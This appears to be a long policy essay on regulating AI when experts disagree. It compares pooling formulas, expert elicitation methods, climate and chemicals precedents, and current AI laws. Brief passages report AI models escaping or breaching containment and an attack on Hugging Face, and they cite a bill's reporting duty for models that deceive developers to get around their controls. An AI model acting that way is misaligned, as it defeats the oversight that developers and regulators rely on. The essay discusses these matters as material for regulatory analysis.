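A benefit of 0.037°C is hard to compare with a cost in dollars. Economists compare them using the social cost of carbon, the estimated damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They run a model of the climate and the economy with and without the extra tonne, and take the difference in damage for each future year. They then convert each year's difference into its value today and add up the results.

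Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond or how well people will adapt, so economists estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by each extra ton of carbon dioxide, under many different assumptions. For the first official US estimate, in 2010, a government working group ran three models under five scenarios, 10,000 times each, and averaged the 150,000 results for each discount rate. An advocate can hardly change that average by pointing to a single alarming or reassuring run.

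The discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future damage, is much easier to exploit. Damage of D dollars in t years' time, at a rate of r, is worth

D / (1 + r)ᵗ

today. Because climate damage lasts for centuries, small changes in r have very large effects. The official American estimates of 2021 and 2023, for a tonne emitted in 2020, show how much depends on it:

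| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years | Official estimate per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.76 | $14 (2021) |
| 3% | $5.20 | $51 (2021) |
| 2.5% | $8.46 | $76 (2021), $120 (2023) |
| 2% | $13.80 | $190 (2023) |
| 1.5% | $22.56 | $340 (2023) |

A rule that costs $100 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it prevents would fail a cost-benefit test if the damage from a tonne is valued at $51, and pass if it is valued at $190. Supporters of a high discount rate, which lowers the value placed on future damage, point out that a government could invest the money elsewhere and leave future generations richer. Supporters of a low rate reply that harm matters just as much when the people harmed are born later. More climate research can't settle this disagreement, so each side can choose a defensible rate that gives the answer it wants.

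Regulators also choose whose damage to count. Trump's first administration counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%, which lowered the social cost of carbon to between about $1 and $7 a tonne. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole world wherever it comes from, so if every country counted only its own damage, together they would do too little. Still, one can argue that American regulators should weigh costs to Americans against benefits to Americans.

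Since 2025 the government has gone further, and EPA noted in the rescission that federal agencies no longer use the social cost of carbon at all. Leaving the figure out of an analysis has the same effect as setting it at zero. EPA claims in its fact sheet that the rescission will save Americans over $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the standards for cars and power plants will cost about $780 billion through dirtier air, in addition to the lost climate benefits. The two figures cover different sets of rules, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but quoting only the savings leaves out large costs.

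A government could limit this kind of selection by fixing the rate and the scope before it considers any particular rule, and by publishing the result at several rates. Officials could still change the method after an election, as they did in 2017, 2021 and 2025, but they would have to do so openly and for every rule at once.

### An adviser with a legal role

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 created a permanent body of scientific advisers, the Climate Change Committee, which has a chair and five to eight other members. About twelve years before each five-year period begins, the committee recommends a carbon budget, which limits the country's total emissions for that period. Ministers must consider the advice before they ask Parliament to approve a budget. If they choose a different level, they must publish their reasons.

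The committee also reports to Parliament every year on whether the country is on course, and the government has to reply. In 2019 it recommended that Britain cut its net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament made this the legal target within two months. Courts can enforce the duties in the Act. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful.

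A British minister who disliked the committee's advice could do as Wright did and commission a report from five dissenting scientists. But that report would not replace the committee's advice, and the minister would still have to explain publicly why the government was departing from it. The committee's members also have to recommend a number, so they can't avoid a decision by calling for more research.

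The arrangement still depends on politicians. Ministers appoint the members, so a government could gradually fill the committee with people who share its views, although the Act tells ministers which kinds of expertise to look for. Ministers can also neglect the committee, which went without a permanent chair for about two years after June 2023. Parliament can abolish it, and in October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party returned to power.

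## Combining expert estimates by a rule set in advance

A regulator that collects estimates from every expert, not just the ones that interested parties put forward, still has to turn those estimates into a decision. The usual way is pooling, which combines the experts' probabilities into one number by a formula. The choice of formula can change the decision as much as the choice of experts, so the regulator needs to choose the formula before seeing the estimates.

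### Four formulas and one panel

The invented panel of ten experts gave estimates of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 25 and 50%. There are four common ways to pool them:

- The mean is 11.4%.
- The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest estimates first, which gives 7.9%.
- The median, here the midpoint of the middle two estimates, is 5%.
- The geometric mean of odds is 4.1%.

The last of these needs some explanation. The odds of an event with probability p are o = p / (1 − p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. To pool n experts, the regulator multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

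G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = G / (1 + G)

For the panel, G is about 0.042, which converts to 4.1%.

Suppose the rule in the earlier example costs $12 billion and so has an action threshold of 6%. The regulator would adopt the rule under the mean or the trimmed mean and reject it under the median or the geometric mean of odds. Anyone who can choose the formula after seeing the estimates can therefore choose the decision. The same would happen with the real estimates from the 22 people in the 2024 study, which had a mean of about 12% and a median of 2.2%.

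### Adding one expert

Fixing the formula doesn't stop an interested party from trying to add someone to the panel.

| Formula | Ten experts | With an eleventh who says 0.0001% | With an eleventh who says 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 11.4% | 10.3% | 19.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 7.9% | 7.1% | 12.6% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7.9% |

One very low estimate cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than half but barely affects the mean. One very high estimate nearly doubles both. With a threshold of 6%, a single new expert can reverse only the decision based on the geometric mean here, because the 99% estimate raises it above the threshold. Getting the mean below 6% would take nine new experts who all said zero.

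If one expert gives an outcome a probability of zero, the geometric mean of all the experts' estimates is also zero, whatever the others think. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this "veto effect". In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%, so the geometric mean would have put the risk at zero. A regulator can replace zeros with a small minimum, but people can then argue about the minimum. If an eleventh expert says zero, the panel's pooled figure is 2.9% with a minimum of 0.1%, and 0.9% with a minimum of one in a billion.

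The median doesn't move in either case, but packing the panel can still change it. Adding two experts who both say 10% or more would raise it to 7.5%, above the threshold. The median also ignores how high the high estimates are. If the four most worried experts all raised their estimates to 90%, the mean would rise to 37% and the median would still be 5%.

### Arguments for each formula

The argument for the mean is that it fits how expected loss is calculated. If a regulator thinks each of ten experts is equally likely to be right, it should use the average of their ten probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses two experts who say 1% and 10%. The mean of their estimates is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 3.2%.

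The case for the geometric mean is that someone who says one in a million may know something that someone who says one in a thousand doesn't, and the arithmetic mean treats the two answers almost identically. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also reports that this kind of pooling typically beats the arithmetic mean on real-world data, citing a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues. That study used geopolitical questions whose answers became known, so nobody can run the same test on forecasts of extinction.

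*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains that each formula also has a logical flaw that the other avoids. Suppose two experts both put the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, but one attributes 1% to misuse and 9% to loss of control, and the other the reverse. The arithmetic mean gives 10% whether the regulator pools the totals or pools each cause separately and adds the results. The geometric mean of odds gives 10% for the totals, but pooling each cause separately gives 3.1% each, or 6.1% in total. A party that wants a lower figure can therefore ask the regulator to split the question.

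When new evidence arrives, the mean gives different answers depending on whether the estimates are updated before or after averaging. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, and both agree that a new finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. If each expert updates first, their estimates rise to 9% and 91%, with a mean of 50%. If the regulator averages first and then updates, it gets 77%. The geometric mean gives the same answer in either order. No formula can avoid both flaws, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), though some statisticians reply that a group needn't reason like one person. The regulator therefore has to set the wording of the question and the order of the steps in advance, as well as the formula.

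### Experts who exaggerate

Experts on the panel may also exaggerate to move the result. They have reason to if their answers influence decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, follows its advisory committees about 70% of the time, according to *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021). Suppose the panellist who believes 15% thinks the mean of 11.4% is too low. By claiming to believe 50%, he can raise the mean to 14.9%, close to the 15% he believes. If the panel used the median, he would gain nothing by exaggerating, because his estimate is already above the median and raising it further wouldn't change the result.

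Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that the median resists this kind of exaggeration when a group judges a single quantity. Any other fixed position in the ranking resists it too, so a cautious regulator could use the 75th percentile, which is 15% for the panel. Panels should have an odd number of members, because an expert next to the midpoint of an even panel can still shift the median a little.

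A regulator can also make the median more cautious by adding fixed votes of its own, which Laraki and Varloot, following the economist Hervé Moulin, call phantom voters. If it adds three votes for 10% to the invented panel, the median becomes 10%. Six of the ten experts gave estimates below 10%, and the median would fall below 10% only if a seventh did too. The added votes work much like a chemical regulator's default assumption.

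This protection weakens when experts judge several connected quantities. Suppose three experts estimate both the probability and the size of a harm:

| | Probability | Size of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1% | $5 trillion | $50 billion |
| Expert 2 | 5% | $2 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expert 3 | 20% | $0.1 trillion | $20 billion |
| Median | 5% | $2 trillion | $50 billion |

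Multiplying the experts' median probability by their median size of harm gives an expected harm of $100 billion, but the median of their individual expected harms is $50 billion. A rule that cost $15 billion and removed a fifth of the harm would be worth adopting under the first figure but not the second. Dietrich and List show that no reasonable formula avoids all such problems when three or more quantities are linked.

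They also prove that the median of a growing group gets closer to the truth, as long as the members judge independently and none leans too far one way. For example, in 1907 the statistician Francis Galton found that the median of about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox was off by less than 1%. AI researchers' judgements are not independent, so a larger panel of them may repeat a shared mistake.

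### Delphi and IDEA

The quality of a pooled number depends on the quality of the estimates that go into it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told a panel in June 2026 that experts like phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He added that well-known forecasters have little reason to commit to numbers, because they mostly stand to lose status. Structured elicitation makes them give numbers, and it records their reasons.

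The 272-expert survey of AI risks used the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Between rounds of questions, a facilitator summarises the experts' answers and reasons without naming anyone, which makes it harder for a famous or forceful expert to dominate. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study usually takes three to four months, which is a long time in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

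The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version of Delphi. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets it out for ecologists and conservation agencies, who often have to rely on expert judgement. Experts research the question and make a private first estimate. They then discuss their differences, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and make a second private estimate without having to agree with the group. The organiser pools the second estimates by a formula. In one application, 76 participants in eight groups used the protocol to estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef.

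Either procedure can remove disagreements caused by misreading the question, but the 2024 study suggests that neither would do much to reduce the disagreement over AI catastrophe.

### Cooke's method

Delphi and IDEA usually give all experts equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, experts give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

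These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, and a well-calibrated expert should find 5, 45, 45 and 5% of the true answers in them. If pₖ stands for these expected shares, sₖ for the shares that actually occurred and N for the number of questions, the expert's error is

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

An expert's accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The method multiplies this score by a second one, which rewards narrow ranges, to get the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off get no weight.

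Small differences in performance can greatly change an expert's weight. With 20 questions, an expert scores a perfect 1 if her four intervals contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers. An expert whose intervals contain 4, 6, 6 and 4, because her ranges are too narrow, scores about 0.006. If the two scored equally for narrowness, the first would get more than 150 times the weight of the second.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 uses of Cooke's method between 2006 and 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, and weighting them by performance gave more accurate and more precise results than weighting them equally. Cooke was assessing his own method, but other evidence also supports it. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* describes how Eggstaff and colleagues tested it on 62 studies, using some of the questions to set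 the weights and the rest to check them, and again found that performance weighting did better.

Whoever picks the test questions influences how much weight each expert gets, which is a weakness for a regulator. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites one view that the Classical Method probably needs more than ten questions to work well, and an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Questions whose answers share a cause reveal less about an expert than the same number of independent questions. If ten questions are about AI test scores, one surprising breakthrough can make a careful expert wrong on all ten.

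Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated overlap between the questions used to score experts and found that the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. He then reanalysed 45 published studies and found that allowing for moderate overlap shifted more than 5% of the total weight among experts in 29–44% of them. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

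### Accuracy and fear of catastrophe

Cooke's method suits a question such as how poisonous a new chemical is to people, because toxicologists have measured many similar chemicals. There are no similar AI catastrophes to ask experts about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) instead recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on AI milestones six to 24 months away. That would help only if forecasters who predict these milestones well are also better at predicting catastrophe.

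The forecasting tournament described earlier, which ran in 2022 with 169 participants, offers a partial test. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by their accuracy on those questions would therefore have barely favoured either the worried or the unworried.

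Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but the experts were more accurate on AI. Both groups had forecast scores on three tests of language models and the year AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes of these four questions a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology, expecting green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

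The same tournament could therefore support opposite weightings. The median estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Someone who wanted a higher combined estimate could propose weighting the groups by their accuracy on the AI questions alone, where the experts did better, while someone who wanted a lower one could propose using all 38 questions, where the superforecasters did just as well. The AI questions seem more relevant, but there were only four, and they all depended on how fast AI improved, which a person can predict correctly while being wrong about whether AI will kill anyone.

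The results support pooling itself, since the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But the median didn't clearly beat a simple formula that assumed existing trends would continue. Regulators can't use such a formula for human extinction, because there is no past trend to extrapolate.

### Splitting the risk into steps

Another approach is to stop asking for the probability of catastrophe directly and ask about the events that would have to lead up to it. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply the idea to AI. Their six steps are to choose scenarios, break each one into parts, estimate the risk without AI, pick measurable signs of AI's abilities, estimate how much those abilities increase each part of the risk, and combine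 the results. For cyberattacks, the calculation is roughly

expected damage per year = A × M × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ) × D

where A is the number of attackers, M the attempts each makes in a year, each q the chance of completing one stage after the earlier ones have succeeded, and D the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a range for each quantity using the IDEA protocol, and a computer draws thousands of random values from the ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

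The method compares the risk with and without AI, which gives a regulator the estimate of marginal risk that opponents of regulation often ask for. It also lets experts who disagree about the total risk find out which stage they disagree about, and that stage may be testable.

Multiplying estimates compounds small biases. Suppose 100 attackers each try five times a year, an attack has four stages that each have a 50% chance of success, and each successful attack does $1 million in damage. The expected damage is about $31 million a year. If an interested party persuades the regulator to use 60% for every stage, the estimate rises to about $65 million, although no single change looks unreasonable.

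Experts can disagree about the steps too. In an earlier study, Murray and other researchers asked two panels how likely attackers would be to develop malware successfully with help from language models of varying ability. Lorenz and Fritz report that the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. That difference is still much easier to work with than a 170-fold gap in estimates of extinction risk.

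The method is least developed for the risks experts disagree about most. Murray and colleagues intend it to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, and they exclude diffuse harms such as job losses. They acknowledge that too little data exists on actual harm from AI to check most of the results. A model can also leave out a route to disaster that nobody thought of, which is a serious problem when estimating the risk of loss of control.

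*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no agreement on best practice for risk modelling. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, so developers have considerable freedom to choose a favourable method. Classical risk assessment also assumes that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is much harder for an AI system that people use for almost anything.

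### Language models as stand-in experts

Risk models with hundreds of quantities need more estimates than busy experts can provide. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models. They gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and ran them through a Delphi process with another copy as facilitator.

The researchers first tested the models on known results, asking them to estimate how often a particular AI agent succeeds at a set of cybersecurity tasks, given other agents' results. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tests, most of this skill disappeared, so the models were relying on prior information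 about particular systems.

On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one human panel's on average, closer than the two human panels were to each other. Agreement was weaker on long-range questions. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, both models' estimates were about half the human median.

Because a panel of models can be rerun quickly, mistakes are easy to find. The models gave oddly low estimates of ransom payments, and their written reasons showed that most had multiplied the usual payment by the 30% chance that a victim pays at all. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again, which removed most of the gap. But a lobbyist could run a panel fifty times with different models and wordings and publish only the most useful result. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set the model, the prompt and the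 number of runs in advance.

The models are much worse at representing disagreement. Copies of one model with different backgrounds differed by only 2.4 points on the ransomware questions before discussion and by 0.5 afterwards. Switching to a different model changed the estimates by 4.4 points even after discussion. The agents' ranges on the cybersecurity tests contained the true answer only 39–80% of the time. Models also agreed far more than people do in Kauk's study, where 241 of them clustered around a 10% existential risk. A panel of models may be useful for filling in the steps of a risk model, but it would be a poor way to find out how divided experts are.

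### What a pooled number hides

The invented panel's mean is 11.4%, the same as if ten experts had all said 11.4%, so a policymaker who saw only the mean couldn't tell whether the experts agreed or differed by a factor of 500. If five experts said 0.12% and five said 20%, the mean would be about 10%, an estimate none of them gave.

The difference doesn't matter to a regulator who has to act immediately and cares only about expected loss, but it matters a great deal to one deciding whether to wait, because research showing which experts were right would be worth far more when they disagree. Defenders of structured judgement accept this. Its purpose, in a phrase Research Outreach quotes, is to "quantify uncertainty, not to remove it".

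A regulator can keep the disagreement visible by publishing every estimate beside the pooled figure, along with the number of experts whose estimates exceed the threshold. It can also publish the results of other formulas, as long as the decision still follows the formula chosen beforehand.

Publishing all the estimates gives lobbyists and campaigners more numbers to quote selectively. Quoting 0.1% or 50% would not change the decision under the existing rule, because the formula already includes both, but it could help them persuade legislators to change the formula, the threshold or the panel's membership.

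## What AI regulation can take from these rules

Regulators of chemicals, tobacco and climate had to act while experts disagreed, or while someone was paying to make them appear to disagree. Their rules differ in ways that matter for AI.

| | Chemicals | Tobacco | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A tonne a year in Europe; in some laws, a cancer risk above a fixed level | An application to sell a new product | Evidence that a pollutant may endanger health or welfare |
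| Default assumption | For most carcinogens, no dose is entirely safe | A new product stays off the market | Uncertainty alone is no reason to postpone precautions |
| Burden of proof | The company in Europe, often the regulator in the US | The company, except for cigarettes already on sale in 2007 | The regulator, which from 2007 also had to justify doing nothing |
| Choice of panel | Agency staff, with outside reviewers | In 1962, people with no public position, with a veto for each side | The IPCC's bureau picks authors from many countries |
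| Known way round | Change the default, as EPA proposed for formaldehyde | Exempt old products and ask for more research | Reinterpret the law so that the science stops mattering |

### What carries over

AI regulators can't copy the numbers in these rules. A toxicologist can give rats half the dose and count the tumours, but AI has no equivalent of a dose. The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to its abilities, and nobody knows how the chance of a disaster rises with computing power. AI has also caused few disasters, so regulators can't count deaths as epidemiologists did for smoking.

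Expert assessment is also slow compared with AI development. An IPCC assessment takes five to seven years and EPA spent eighteen years on a single gas, while AI companies release new models every few months. Many of the best-informed experts also work for the companies that a law would regulate, so a panel can draw on their knowledge only by accepting a conflict of interest.

The procedures are easier to borrow. A law can use a trigger that outsiders can check, make companies supply data before they sell, state what evidence would displace a default, and oblige ministers to answer their advisers in public. None of this requires agreement on the probability of catastrophe. Several AI laws and bills already contain some of these features:

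| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Trigger for the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Over 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the European Commission |
| SB 53, California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
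| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Before House committees since 23 July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for the biggest spenders |
| Anthropic's draft bill, US | Not introduced, and under revision | For blocking a model, an imminent catastrophic risk |

The test for each rule, as with the invented panel of ten, is whether it requires the same thing when an opponent of regulation chooses the witnesses as when a supporter does.

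### Counting operations

The first four rules in the table depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model. This count is AI's closest counterpart to the tonne in Europe's chemicals law. The developer knows the number, and an inspector can check it against records of chips and electricity. Experts' opinions about extinction can't change it, so a computing threshold passes the test in both directions.

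A computing threshold responds less well to facts, because computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. Suppose better methods halve the operations needed for a given ability every year. In three years, a model as capable as one that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold but still above the European one.

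The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows officials to raise the computing threshold but not to lower it. Raising it makes sense if ordinary models come to need more computing, but officials would need Congress to change the law to cover a small, dangerous model. The EU's threshold works more like a chemical regulator's default. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a model above 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show that it is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable.

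Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor proxy for risk, but argue that it may be the only workable one until governments can test models well themselves. Their argument supports a duty to register much better than it supports a ban on release. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer would only have to do some paperwork to register it, but could lose the product under a ban.

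### Europe's sixty experts

The EU also has a panel of 60 scientists who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model. An alert needs a simple majority, so 31 votes if everyone takes part. If each member votes for an alert when they think the risk exceeds a certain level, the alert passes when the panel's median estimate exceeds that level, so a few members with extreme views can't decide the outcome on their own. Only a third of the panel, or 20 members, need to agree to ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. This lower threshold is sensible because a mistaken request for documents does much less harm than a mistaken alert.

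The easier way to influence such a panel is to choose its members. The Commission appointed all 60 in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. No more than three could come from any one country, at least 80% had to be from Europe, and nobody could have a conflict of interest with an AI provider. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists the members and publishes their declarations of interest. They include Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned about extinction, and Adam Gleave and Marius Hobbhahn, who made their careers in AI safety research. Since leaders in AI safety give much higher estimates of the risk than other AI researchers, a company could reasonably complain that the panel leans towards concern.

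That would matter a lot if the panel voted on the probability of extinction. It matters less for an alert, because an alert has to set out facts about a particular model and the Commission still decides what to do next. The exclusion of company employees rules out worried insiders such as Evan Hubinger as well as relaxed ones. A later Commission could appoint a more complacent panel from 2028, though it would have to do so in public.

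The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The first formal requests for information came on 24 August, three weeks after those powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The panel later contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' escapes. The companies had to disclose every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

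A regulator can ask good questions only about things it knows have happened. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. The Commission's unit for evaluating models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so a company that wanted to delay could send it more documents than it can read. Companies can also lobby over when rules take effect. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product.

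### Rules that produce evidence

The fifteen process rules that Casper and colleagues propose are all evidence-seeking. A government would set up an institute to study AI, and developers would register their most powerful models. They would document what each model is for, what they and independent assessors think of its risks, how they protect it from theft, how much computing it used and how they could shut it down. Regulators would see the full documents, with a redacted version made public. Other rules cover labels on AI-generated content, whistleblowers, incident reports and monitoring after release. The most unusual one would let courts compare a defendant's documents with its competitors', so that a careless company couldn't pass off poor precautions as normal.

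By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen in February 2025, and the United States had fully adopted one. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined had the rule about courts.

A developer would have to provide these documents whether the risk of catastrophe was 0.1% or 50%, so the rules pass the test easily. To the objection that the information might lead to stricter laws later, Casper and colleagues reply that it could do so only by persuading legislators, which is what people who ask for evidence-based policy should want. This is a good answer for the public, but a company might fight a reporting duty that costs it almost nothing because the information could lead to stricter laws.

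A study that can't change the decision isn't worth waiting for, as the example of the $6 billion rule showed. For the same reason, a reporting duty is much more useful if the law also states which reports would change what happens next.

The experts whom Governor Newsom consulted after his veto of SB 1047 favoured gathering evidence. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, recommended greater transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. It used tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings about industries that know more than the public does. It counted modelling and historical comparison as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. Rishi Bommasani was one of its lead writers. Casper and colleagues had criticised his and Li's earlier call for strong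 evidence, but the two groups ended up recommending many of the same rules.

SB 53 made several of them law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. A state agency must also advise California's legislature every year on whether the law's definitions need updating, which is a modest way to keep up with rapid change.

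Both laws let each company decide what to promise in its framework, so a company can comply by promising little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state AI laws that passed were the modest ones that mirror what industry already does. SB 53 resists selective quoting partly because it requires little that depends on the size of the risk.

Companies can also exploit the definition of an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but not if this happens during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". That exception is reasonable, since researchers provoke deception on purpose to study it, but it also gives a company with something to hide a reason to call more of its work an evaluation. Whistleblowers and outside auditors are the main protection against this, because they can see whether the work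 was really an evaluation.

### If-then commitments

Evidence changes a decision more reliably if the regulator has decided beforehand what each result will lead to. Under an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous ability and the precautions it will take if tests find it. For example, if a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, the developer will guard the model more closely and block certain requests. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares such tests to tripwires. Nobody has to predict when a model will acquire the ability, so an expert who expects it next year and one who expects it in 2060 can agree to the same commitment.

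Developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. So an interested party that can't win by quoting experts on catastrophe can instead dispute whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Suppose 10% of beginners can complete a dangerous laboratory task without AI and 30% can with it. Suppose also that the precautions apply only if a trial finds a statistically significant difference. With 20 people in each group, a standard test at the usual 5% level would detect this tripling only about a third of the time. With 100 in each group, the test would detect it about 95% of the time. A company that preferred not to take the precautions would run the small trial, much as the propagandist in Weatherall's model paid for small studies. It could also give the volunteers too little time, or too little help using the model.

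Putting the burden of proof on the company can reverse that incentive. If the precautions apply unless a trial rules out a large increase, a small trial is no use to the company, because its results are too imprecise to rule out much. Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that they were necessary, but it couldn't clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. A regulator could require every developer to do the same. It could also set the size of the trial, choose who runs it, and insist on seeing every trial a company starts.

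A voluntary commitment also holds only as long as the company wants to keep it. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues warn that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint, and they want governments to harmonise, verify and enforce the commitments.

Governments also need to make their own preparations, which often depend on forecasts. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000 a year. The sceptics in the 2024 study gave a median probability of 0.12% for a catastrophe by 2100, which is about one in 64,000 a year if spread evenly. Even the sceptics' estimate is therefore high enough to meet the likelihood threshold, but the two-year limit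 would exclude most of the risk.

Their alternative is to ask which abilities a government would need across many scenarios, without ranking the scenarios by probability. They tried this on four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each, they gathered scenarios covering every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. They then ranked the government's possible responses under several decision rules, from "useful whatever happens" to "insurance against the worst case". Most of the rules gave similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. The main exception was a rule that counted only responses able to stop a crisis by themselves, which favoured restricting model deployment.

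If that result holds up, officials who disagree about the odds could still agree on what to build first. But the researchers rated only 13 of 65 possible responses, at most twice each, and did the rating themselves. Whoever picks the scenarios also has a lot of influence. Twelve of the fifteen disasters that American emergency planners once used were terrorist attacks, which skewed the resulting list of needs.

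### Who has to convince whom

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the most developed AI safety bill before the US Congress. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. This threshold keeps the debate off extinction, the risk experts disagree about most.

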